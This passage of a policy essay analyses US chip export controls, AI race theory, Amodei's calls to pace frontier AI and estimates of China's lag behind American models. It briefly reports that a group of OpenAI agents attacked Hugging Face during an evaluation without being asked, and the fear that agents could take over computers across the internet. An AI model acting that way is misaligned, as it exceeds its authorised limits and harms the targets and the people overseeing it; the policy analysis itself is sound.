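| Enmity grows further | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

Chip controls can therefore reduce the risk by widening the gap, but they can also increase it by making each side more afraid of losing to the other. If the gap grows by half and enmity also grows by half, the risk is the same as before. People who believe the controls deepen an arms race expect the increase in enmity to outweigh the wider gap.

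Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams, or giving them more information about each other's capabilities, can increase the danger. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to take less care. The numbers in the table are invented, and nobody has measured enmity between governments on this scale. The model also leaves out much of real politics, including agreements, spying and the chance that the two sides understand the danger differently.

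The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a newer model, from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players decide whether to race. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, how bad losing control of the AI would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. Both may pause, or both may race. They may also both prefer to pause but each fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower races to catch up.

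Advocates of chip controls have this last case in mind, since they want to stop China from using an American pause to take the lead. In the Leuven model, however, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Cutting its chip supply might make the sprint too slow to succeed, but it would not change that view or give the follower a reason to take more care.

### Rivals at home

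The safety argument assumes that American developers will use some of the country's lead over China to work on safety. But these developers also compete with each other, so a laboratory that pauses for three months may stay ahead of every Chinese developer and still lose its customers to an American competitor.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a capabilities index. In 2026 it counted 17 changes at the top of the index between February 2024 and June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and a three-month pause would last almost twice that long.

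A small extension of the 2013 model shows why controls on China don't make the leading American laboratory safer when it has a close domestic rival. Suppose a Chinese laboratory is 0.3 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.5 between them. If it were the only rival, the leader could maintain a safety level of 0.6. But suppose another American laboratory is only 0.05 behind, with an enmity of 0.25 between it and the leader. The leader can then maintain a level of only 0.2. If tighter controls push the Chinese laboratory 0.5 behind, the American rival is still 0.05 behind, so the leader's safety level stays at 0.2.

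Regulation could require all American laboratories to meet the same safety standard, so that none of them could get ahead by taking less care. The size of the US lead over China would then determine how strict the standard could be. The argument for chip controls is much stronger if the controls are combined with such rules.

A longer lead could make such rules easier to pass, because opponents often say that regulation will let China win. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and so "every month counts". Someone who reasons this way might accept a three-month delay if the lead were two years, but a government that shared Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead would still reject it.

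### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei's essay of September 2026 supported controls and also called for American companies to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and progress had become much faster since that summer. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet.

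His first reason is in tension with what he wrote in January 2025, when he named AI's ability to build better AI as a possible way to turn a temporary American lead into a lasting one. He now thought developers must pursue that same process "very carefully, if at all".

The essay proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some such agreements might be illegal. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step directly addresses the problem of domestic rivals, which his 2025 essay on export controls did not.

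Amodei wanted to keep and strengthen the controls on China. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he urged policymakers not to sell China advanced AI chips, to act against smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation. He said democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible", much as Sullivan had in 2022. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supported restrictions on chipmaking tools and insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies.

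The New Indian Express wrote that the essay asked the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time, and called this an unresolved tension. Both are possible if the measures against China slow it more than pacing slows the United States. ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones so closely. If the United States could stop them from following so closely, its laboratories could slow down by about half a year and eventually be as far ahead as they are now, but their lead would be smaller than if they had not slowed down.

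Critics doubted that Amodei was the right person to set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf also asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the most advanced development. He still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he wanted the US government to hold "the line on export controls" while it talked to China about safety. He also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial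 lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own race to build superintelligence leads its competitors to race too.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic said that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models until it was confident that it had better safeguards.

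These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work even with American competitors close behind, but they are weak evidence for the argument about China. The companies acted because their own systems had misbehaved, and the August pauses were short enough to fit within a lead of two or three months. It would be stronger evidence if a company paused for three months, without an incident forcing it to, because its country was a year ahead.

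## The argument that the controls deepen an arms race

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think the chip controls made those risks worse by giving China and the United States more reason to hurry and less reason to cooperate. There is some evidence that the controls made it harder for the two countries to work together on AI safety, but much less evidence that they drove China to try to build the most advanced AI first. Several critics of an AI race also say little against the controls.

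### Questions from the first week

On October 14, 2022, a week after the US announced the controls, someone in the effective altruism movement posted a quick analysis online for readers concerned with global catastrophes. The writer was surprised that so few people had discussed how the controls might affect other dangers, and listed three groups of questions.

The first group was about when, if ever, China might catch up with the United States in AI, and whether that would be before or after very powerful AI arrived. The answer depended on whether allies joined the controls and how well Beijing responded. The author could not tell whether the delay would last years or decades, and thought the controls might eventually produce a strong Chinese AI industry independent of the United States. If so, the controls would look better to someone who expects powerful AI in five years than to someone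 who expects it in thirty.

The second group was about war. The author wrote that research on whether trade keeps countries at peace is surprisingly mixed, but that cutting ties in critical industries could plausibly make war more likely, because each side would lose less if fighting interrupted its supplies. On the other hand, the moment when one power overtakes another may be especially dangerous, and the controls might postpone it.

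The third group was about cooperation on climate change, pandemics and the use of space. The author thought some problems need common rules, but did not think cooperation was always the answer, since competition and a variety of policies can also protect the world from a single mistake. The author did not say whether the controls made a catastrophe more or less likely overall.

Commenters on the post were more willing to take sides. One, who had taught Chinese undergraduates online, thought the controls showed Beijing that the United States considered AI central to military power and believed it was in an arms race. The commenter thought this was very likely to make China put more money and talent into its AI plans, and said many of the students already treated learning about AI as a patriotic duty.

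Another commenter argued that once China no longer relied on American chips, Washington could not pressure it to accept safety standards by threatening to cut off the supply. The commenter also thought the controls made war more likely, and that losing Taiwan would probably be better than raising the chance of nuclear war by 0.1%.

These comments mix several ways in which the controls could do harm. The evidence for each is different, and so is the best reply.

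### A signal that AI decides national power

The controls may have persuaded China's leaders that AI would determine which country was stronger. That would increase the danger only if they did not already believe it and responded by putting more resources into the most advanced models. Those extra resources would also have to outweigh the loss of chips, and the resulting hurry would have to make Chinese or American developers less careful.

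Beijing probably needed little persuading to compete in AI, though the October 2022 controls may have made it more urgent. In 2017 it published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Transformer traces American fears of a race to that plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites an October 2018 speech in which Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must take the high ground in core AI technologies.

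It is also doubtful that the extra effort went into a race for AGI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be in one. Most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Its leaders had not made AGI a national target and were trying to spread AI through the economy. Transformer made a similar case in 2026, noting that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI.

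If they are right, almost three years of chip controls had not persuaded Beijing to race for AGI. People who say the race is an American invention therefore can't easily claim that the controls had already started one. The controls could still start one later, and outsiders may be wrong about China's intentions. Abiri notes that Beijing's internal debates are so closed that scholars have to infer its aims from public statements and rule changes.

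There is some evidence that competition can weaken Chinese regulation. When China issued rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement that every service get a licence before release, though it kept security assessments and political censorship. Abiri takes this as a sign that the contest with the United States shapes Chinese rules. The change came nine months after the chip controls, but also eight months after the release of ChatGPT, which would have given Beijing a reason to help its own companies even without the controls.

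### Lost interdependence and lost leverage

When Chinese companies depended on advanced chips from Taiwan, a war that destroyed the island's factories would have hurt them too. By cutting China off from the best chips, the controls reduced what it stood to lose in such a war. This matters only if fear of losing chips helped restrain Beijing, which nobody outside its leadership can measure. The controls did not cover most ordinary chips, so China still had a good deal to lose.

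The best reply, made in the October 2022 post, is that slowing China may postpone a dangerous change in relative power. This assumes that wars are more likely when one country is overtaking another, and that the controls delay that moment. The first assumption is respectable, as analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth.

But a country can also start a war because it fears falling permanently behind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that states have attacked rivals to stop them from gaining a decisive advantage. Slowing China might therefore reduce American leaders' fear of being overtaken but increase Chinese leaders' fear of being shut out, by an amount that depends on how decisive Chinese leaders expect AI to be.

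Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that either country would attack over AI. Both have nuclear weapons, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as science fiction. The danger would be greater if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Each side might also misjudge its chances in a war, because AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft.

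The commenter's worry about bargaining power is justified only if Washington would otherwise have sold China chips for years and then threatened to stop unless China adopted safety standards, and if China would have given in. Treasury officials hoped that dependence on American chips would help in talks about AI, but there is no public sign that they planned to demand safety standards. A ban can also be a bargaining tool, since Washington can offer to lift it. That offer is worth something to Beijing for as long as Chinese chips are worse than American ones, which is also how long a threat to stop sales would have worked.

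Alesziegler, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better version of the objection, and argues that a deal to pause AI development requires both leverage and trust. The United States already has plenty of leverage through its global power, but there is little trust between the two countries, so a measure that adds leverage at the expense of trust could make a deal less likely. In alesziegler's view, Washington should have proposed an international framework first and imposed controls only if China refused, saying openly that this was the reason. Western governments had similarly tied their sanctions on Russia to its attack on Ukraine.

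This is a direct objection to the controls from someone who fears superintelligence and wants both countries to stop. But it compares the controls with a joint pause, and as alesziegler says, the Biden administration had no intention of agreeing to one when it imposed the controls.

Someone who disagreed with alesziegler thought the world was much more likely to have to manage without an international agreement, relying on an American lead or something weaker. In that case the controls would help, and lifting them for nothing in return would hardly make an agreement more likely. Alesziegler accepted that the controls help if the plan is to rely on an American lead. The two differed mainly over how likely an agreement was and how much the controls reduced its chances. Alesziegler acknowledged being unsure of the answer.

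Alesziegler also argued that governments usually reserve such broad restrictions on civilian goods for pariah states, so a country that faces them without having attacked anyone has less reason to avoid becoming a pariah. This argument is less convincing, because China kept most of its trade with the rest of the world and would risk losing much more of it by starting a war.

### Safety proposals that look like a ploy

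If the United States proposed that both countries limit the computing power used to train new models, Chinese officials might reasonably see the proposal as another attempt to keep them behind. In October 2022, one online critic challenged anyone who wanted to limit computing power for safety's sake to explain how they would convince China that the limits weren't a trick to cripple its industry. The critic added that export controls had so far been meant to cripple it.

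Chinese diplomats have raised American restrictions in discussions of AI governance. At a UN Security Council debate on AI in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and maliciously obstructing other countries' development, according to Abiri. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that American experts have also said the controls made it harder to work with China on AI governance.

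They also cite the US government's decision to put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on the Entity List. In 2019 the academy had published principles that called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and studying the risks of AGI and superintelligence. The listing was separate from the October 2022 rule, but it penalised one of the Chinese institutions that had already publicly called for what safety strategists wanted.

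Distrust over chips matters only if China would be more willing to accept safety limits without the controls. That is plausible but hard to show, because the measures against Huawei and SMIC had already damaged relations. The best reply to the concern about distrust is that rivals can make agreements without much trust if each can check what the other is doing.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses a simple game to show how little trust two countries might need to hold back from building superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 10 points, and if both build it, each gets 1. If only one builds it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country would therefore rather hold back if the other does too.

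If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Imperfect inspections could give a country that much confidence, and Katzke and Futerman think the huge data centres needed for such a project would be hard to hide.

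They do not apply the game to chip controls, but the controls could change it. If an agreement would leave China permanently behind, China might value mutual restraint at only 3 points. It would then hold back only if it thought the United States was at least 50% likely to do the same. An agreement that gave China access to better chips might raise that value again. The numbers are made up, but the example suggests that how China values an agreement may matter as much as how far it trusts the United States.

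Some of the lost trust might also be recoverable, though perhaps slowly. Alesziegler argues that lifting the controls would restore part of it, and points out that China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s but had normal trade relations by 2000, about half a century later.

### Race talk against regulation at home

Export controls may also lend official support to the idea that the United States is in a race with China, an idea that companies use to oppose safety rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test powerful models before releasing them. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which did not become law. Lawfare quotes advertisements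 supporting the ban that said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

The controls are to blame for this only if they made such arguments more common or more persuasive, and the arguments changed what lawmakers did. Neither is clear. Technology companies were warning about Chinese competition well before October 2022. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, which one official later decided was a sales pitch.

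Controls can also coexist with domestic rules. The Biden administration imposed the controls and required developers to report their largest training runs. People also use the race to argue against the controls. Nvidia says America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and David Sacks, like Biden's Treasury, preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Since both sides talk about winning a race, such talk would probably continue if Washington dropped the controls.

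Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race. The belief rests on three assumptions: that a temporary lead can be made to last, that regulation slows developers enough to matter, and that being first makes a country safer despite the risks of haste. He rejects all three, and thinks that when each country drops its safeguards to get ahead, they all become more vulnerable.

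Chip controls matter to the first assumption because some people hope they will make the American lead last. Abiri doubts they will. He says Chinese companies responded by stockpiling chips, finding ways to use cloud computing and learning to do more with less hardware. If he is right, that would weaken the argument that the controls buy time for safety, but it doesn't show that they deepened an arms race.

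### Opponents of racing and opponents of the controls

These critics have different targets, and only some of them oppose the controls.

| Critic | Main target | View of the chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| alesziegler | The controls themselves | Opposed, unless China first refuses an agreement |
| Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke | The claim that China is racing to AGI | An obstacle to cooperation, according to American experts they cite |
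| Katzke and Futerman | A state project to build superintelligence first | No objection |
| Abiri | Deregulation in the name of winning | Unlikely to produce a lasting lead |

Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it gives a false picture of China and could come true if each government acts on it. He and Loke say that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of China as a justification. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a claim that many people who promote the story benefit from it through investments or lenient regulation. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call for more cooperation with China on AI risks, but they do not ask Washington to lift the chip controls.

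Paul Triolo comes closer to blaming the controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, he presents them as the defensive half of a strategy that also aimed to help American companies reach AGI first. On that reading, the controls were part of the race from the beginning. But there is little evidence that AGI was a motive in 2022.

Katzke and Futerman's "trap" is a problem for anyone who wants a large lead, although they do not discuss the chip controls. They assume, as advocates of racing often do, that the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others, even those with nuclear weapons. A rival that saw this coming would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The leading country would be safe from attack only if its rival had not noticed the danger, could be deceived about the project's progress,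 or still thought it could win. If the rival had not noticed, there would be no need to race. Deceiving it would be very difficult. If it still thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

A longer lead may leave more time for safety work, but it may also make rivals more likely to attack. This is a serious objection to using chip controls to create a large lead, but it depends on superintelligence arriving suddenly and giving its owner overwhelming power. If AI improves gradually, rivals would have time to adapt and less reason to attack.

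Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples can be used to support the controls. Suppose American leaders think they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. They also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control, so they build it. Now suppose chip controls reduce the chance that China can build it to 5%. The United States would then be safer holding back. Katzke and Futerman do not draw this conclusion, but they do say that keeping a general technological advantage over China need not mean racing to superintelligence, and they mention controls on computing power as a possible part of international cooperation.

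Another online critic of arms-race talk explicitly distinguished export controls from aggressive talk about AGI. The critic thought governments could restrict exports and still work together on AI safety, but that such talk might push China to develop AI faster and less safely on its own.

### Useful controls, different aims

Some people concerned about AI risk thought the controls were useful but that the officials behind them had other goals. One online commenter called the controls a step in the right direction and took them as evidence that governing AI through computing power could work. But the commenter thought American policymakers wanted to hold back China's technology rather than pause AI, and expected them to diverge from the safety community over time. The commenter also worried that the controls would make China more likely to see itself in a technology race.

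A more pessimistic reader of the October 2022 post thought it would be very bad news if American officials believed in extremely powerful AI and wanted it to happen while nobody knew how to make it safe.

The difference in aims could affect when a government relaxes the controls. A government that mainly wants commercial or military advantage might relax them in return for a trade concession, or keep them even if China accepted strict limits on dangerous AI. Many safety strategists would want it to keep the controls in the first case and relax them in the second.

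## DeepSeek and the size of the American lead

By late 2026, most estimates put the best Chinese AI models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The effect of the chip controls on that lead is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows how China would have done without them. People on both sides of the argument cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable models shook stock markets in January 2025. DeepSeek trained those models on a chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Its success exposed a flaw in the October 2022 rule but provided little evidence about how well the tighter 2023 rule would work.

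### The chips behind V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, in January 2025. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the H800 as a chip Nvidia developed for the Chinese market to comply with American restrictions. The H800's links to other chips were slow enough to comply with the 2022 rule, and companies that already owned H800s could keep using them after the October 2023 revision.

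DeepSeek trained R1 from the V3 base model using 512 H800 chips, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company published the number of chip-hours each stage took (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour) and priced them at an assumed rent of $2 each.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
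| V3, training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Preparing data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

With all 2,048 chips working without a break, V3 would have taken about 57 days.

DeepSeek kept training costs low partly through the model's design. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than 16-bit ones. Its engineers scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between machines, which avoided most of the delay. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) credits such methods with making up for the H800's limited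 links between chips.

The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to a model of V3's size and predicts about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 was efficient, and its training compute was consistent with known scaling laws. The training run used about 3% of the 10²⁶ operations above which Biden's executive order required American developers to report training runs. This calculation cannot show how many other chips DeepSeek had.

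### What the cost figure leaves out

The $5.6 million figure for V3 became famous, but DeepSeek itself warned that it covered only the official training run. It excludes earlier research and trial runs to test designs and data. The figure is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, so it also doesn't include what DeepSeek spent on buying chips or paying staff. The $294,000 figure for R1 covers even less, because it leaves out the cost of training V3, the base model on which R1 was built.

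The trial runs matter most for chip policy. If they took three times as many chip-hours as the final run, the whole project would have occupied 2,048 chips for about seven and a half months. Finishing in two months would have required about 8,000 chips. DeepSeek also had A100s, which it used to try out its methods for R1 on a smaller model. Nvidia had needed a licence to sell A100s to China since 2022.

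*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) contrasts DeepSeek's 2,048 chips with the "colossal" clusters of other companies, which contain tens or even hundreds of thousands of processors. This compares the chips in one training run with everything a rival has in a cluster, so it makes DeepSeek look somewhat more efficient than it was. But the rivals listed include Alibaba and ByteDance, so at least some Chinese companies had much more computing power than DeepSeek used for V3, two years after the controls began.

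R1 came close to the best American reasoning model that the public could use. In DeepSeek's own comparison with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard mathematics contest and o1 solved 79.2%. R1 scored lower than o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and much lower on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because the model was difficult to access from mainland China.

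### Failure, or too early to tell

Many people concluded that the controls had failed. Abiri still holds that view and treats DeepSeek's use of the H800 as proof that better algorithms can overcome weaker hardware. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls hindered innovation at the firms affected. But the study covers chip companies, which can keep innovating while their country's AI laboratories run short of chips.

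The opposite reading was that the controls had not yet taken effect. Chips last for years, so Chinese laboratories that had stocked up on H800s before October 2023 could train good models on them in 2024. On this view, they would feel the shortage later, once American laboratories had moved to newer chips in much larger numbers. Supporters could also point to Amodei's reply that better methods are most useful to whoever has the most chips, an argument that *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also makes.

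The first reading is right about the 2022 rule as officials wrote it, but it doesn't show that every chip rule would fail, because the 2023 revision would have stopped the chips DeepSeek used. The second reading has the advantage of being testable. It predicts that Chinese laboratories would fall further behind in 2025 and 2026, and most measurements up to the autumn of 2026 do not show this. Its defenders can answer that smuggling, rented chips and the copying of American models kept China close. They may be right, but each of these explanations makes the prediction harder to test.

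### Tencent's weaker chips

The Chinese technology company Tencent released a language model called Hunyuan-Large in November 2024, a month before DeepSeek's V3. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) used it to argue that hardware export controls are futile. The three Berkeley researchers ran no training experiments and relied on clues in the training code and on Tencent's statement that it had trained the model on H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 revision.

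The code used a communications library that works only with Nvidia chips, which ruled out AMD. It also used a 16-bit number format that Nvidia's chips have supported only since the A100 generation, and it let chips read one another's memory directly across a network, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. Only a few recent data-centre chips fit this description. As Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, the code alone does not show whether the chip was an H20, an A100 or an H100, so the identification depends on Tencent's word, though Tencent had little reason to lie about using a legal chip.

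They also found restricted chips in other projects. Tencent said it had run experiments for an image model on A100s, and a team apparently from Tencent had used eight H100s for a model that generates video games. The A100s may predate the controls, and so few H100s could have come from almost anywhere.

The paper does show that a company can train a large and useful model on H20s. Tencent compared Hunyuan-Large with other models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the result is less informative about how close the model came to the best American systems. The code also doesn't show how much more time and money Tencent spent because it used the weaker chip. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, but that is hard to reconcile with the H20's rated processing power, which is less than half that of the older A100. A job limited by arithmetic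 would need at least twice as many H20s as A100s. A rule that doubles the number of chips a Chinese company must buy has made its work more expensive without stopping it.

Most of the software methods in the paper were also available to American laboratories, which could apply them to better chips. To measure the disadvantage of using H20s, someone would have to train the same model on H20s and on H100s and compare the results. Gupta and colleagues recommend a similar test, in which the US government would train models on restricted hardware to learn how far a foreign developer could get.

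### Measuring the lag in months

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publishes the most fully explained estimates of the American lead. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. It used nine sets of problems in five fields, including cyberattacks, software and mathematics. CAISI chose the sets before seeing the results, and two were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on those answers.

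CAISI combines the results with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability score and each problem a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On the scale it used for V4, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the problems that V4 has an even chance of solving. To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for an earlier American model at the same level as V4. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

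The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek selected for its report, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI found almost no gap on public mathematics contests, where V4 and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems in one set. But on CAISI's own unpublished software test, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 scored 44%.

| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
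|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, overall | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, according to CAISI | The same, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyberattacks | About 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, before July 2026 | Open models with the leading ones, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
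| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

The two figures for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 in cyberattacks. The British estimate comes from The Decoder, a technology news site, which reports that the institute had put the gap at six to ten months at the start of 2025. The gap has therefore narrowed in the period when the controls should have begun to hurt. Epoch AI's estimate comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware.

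For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the American lead seemed to have disappeared. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, and people who compared web pages built by different models preferred Kimi K3's to those of any American model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said American officials had taken comfort in estimates that the US was six to 12 months ahead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

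But K3 was well behind the best American models on harder tests. The Decoder cites Epoch AI data in which K3 solved about 39% of the problems on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%. The British and American institutes also jointly tested K3 on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, whereas the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes called these results preliminary and had run only a few of their tests on K3.

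Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that K3 was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that models now improved more in a month than they used to, so a lag of fewer months could still mean a large difference in ability. The lag is also shortest on the day a Chinese model is released and grows until the next release. K3 ranked third in the world in July on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis and ninth two months later, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

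Percentages can mislead even more. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind the best American one, down from 15% early in the year. The two models scored 81.1 and 83.4 on a test called LiveBench. When all the leading models do well on a test, the differences between them shrink, as they did in CAISI's mathematics contests. Converting a 3% gap into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising.

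By late November, the leading American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware, which thought the lag could grow to nine months. Part of the difference came from a recent change in Artificial Analysis's method that counted slightly against Chinese models.

### Open models and Chinese models

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones. The parameters of an open-weight model are published, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. Most leading Chinese models are now open and most leading American ones are closed, so people often use the gap between open and closed models as a stand-in for the gap between China and the United States.

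The lag of open models behind closed ones can be smaller or larger than China's lag behind the United States. Meta's Llama 3.1 was open and American. If a later American open model had become the best in the world, the gap between open and closed models would have shrunk while China's position stayed the same. If a Chinese company kept its best model closed, the lag of open models would overstate China's lag. Kimi K3 is a small example. Moonshot offered it to customers on July 16 but planned to publish it in full only on July 27, so for those eleven days it counted toward China's progress but not toward that of open models.

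The lag of open models is the time a government has before almost anyone can run a system of a given ability and strip out its safeguards. Export controls are meant to affect the lag between countries, and only that lag bears on whether American laboratories can slow down without a Chinese one overtaking them.

### How many chips China has

The controls can only work by limiting computing power, so the supply of chips is more direct evidence of their effect than models' test scores. Chinese firms have four main sources: chips made in China, foreign chips bought legally, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

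China's domestic production of AI chips is small. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* estimates the capacity of Huawei and similar Chinese companies at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and projects that this share will fall to 2.2% in 2027. Chinese capacity could still grow over those two years. If it doubled, Nvidia's would have to grow almost fivefold for the share to fall that far. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in chip design than in volume. The same paper rates Nvidia's H200 as only slightly better than Huawei's Ascend 910C in processing power and memory.

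The December 2024 US ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China may limit Huawei as much as its small output of processors does, because extra processors are of little use without memory. Chinese memory makers could remove this limit, and Huawei's output of finished chips will depend partly on how soon they do.

According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the 2023 revision covered the right chips, and widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. This counts partly in the rule's favour, since buyers have little reason to smuggle chips they can easily buy legally. But it also means that official trade figures miss part of China's supply. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) attributes weak enforcement to both a lack of resources and inefficient methods.

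Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and often legal. As of January 2026, the controls did not stop a Chinese company that was not under sanctions from using restricted chips in a data centre abroad. Gupta and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that iFlytek and SenseTime, both on the Entity List, had used A100s through a cloud company. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting to Chinese customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that data centres in the region now had spare capacity.

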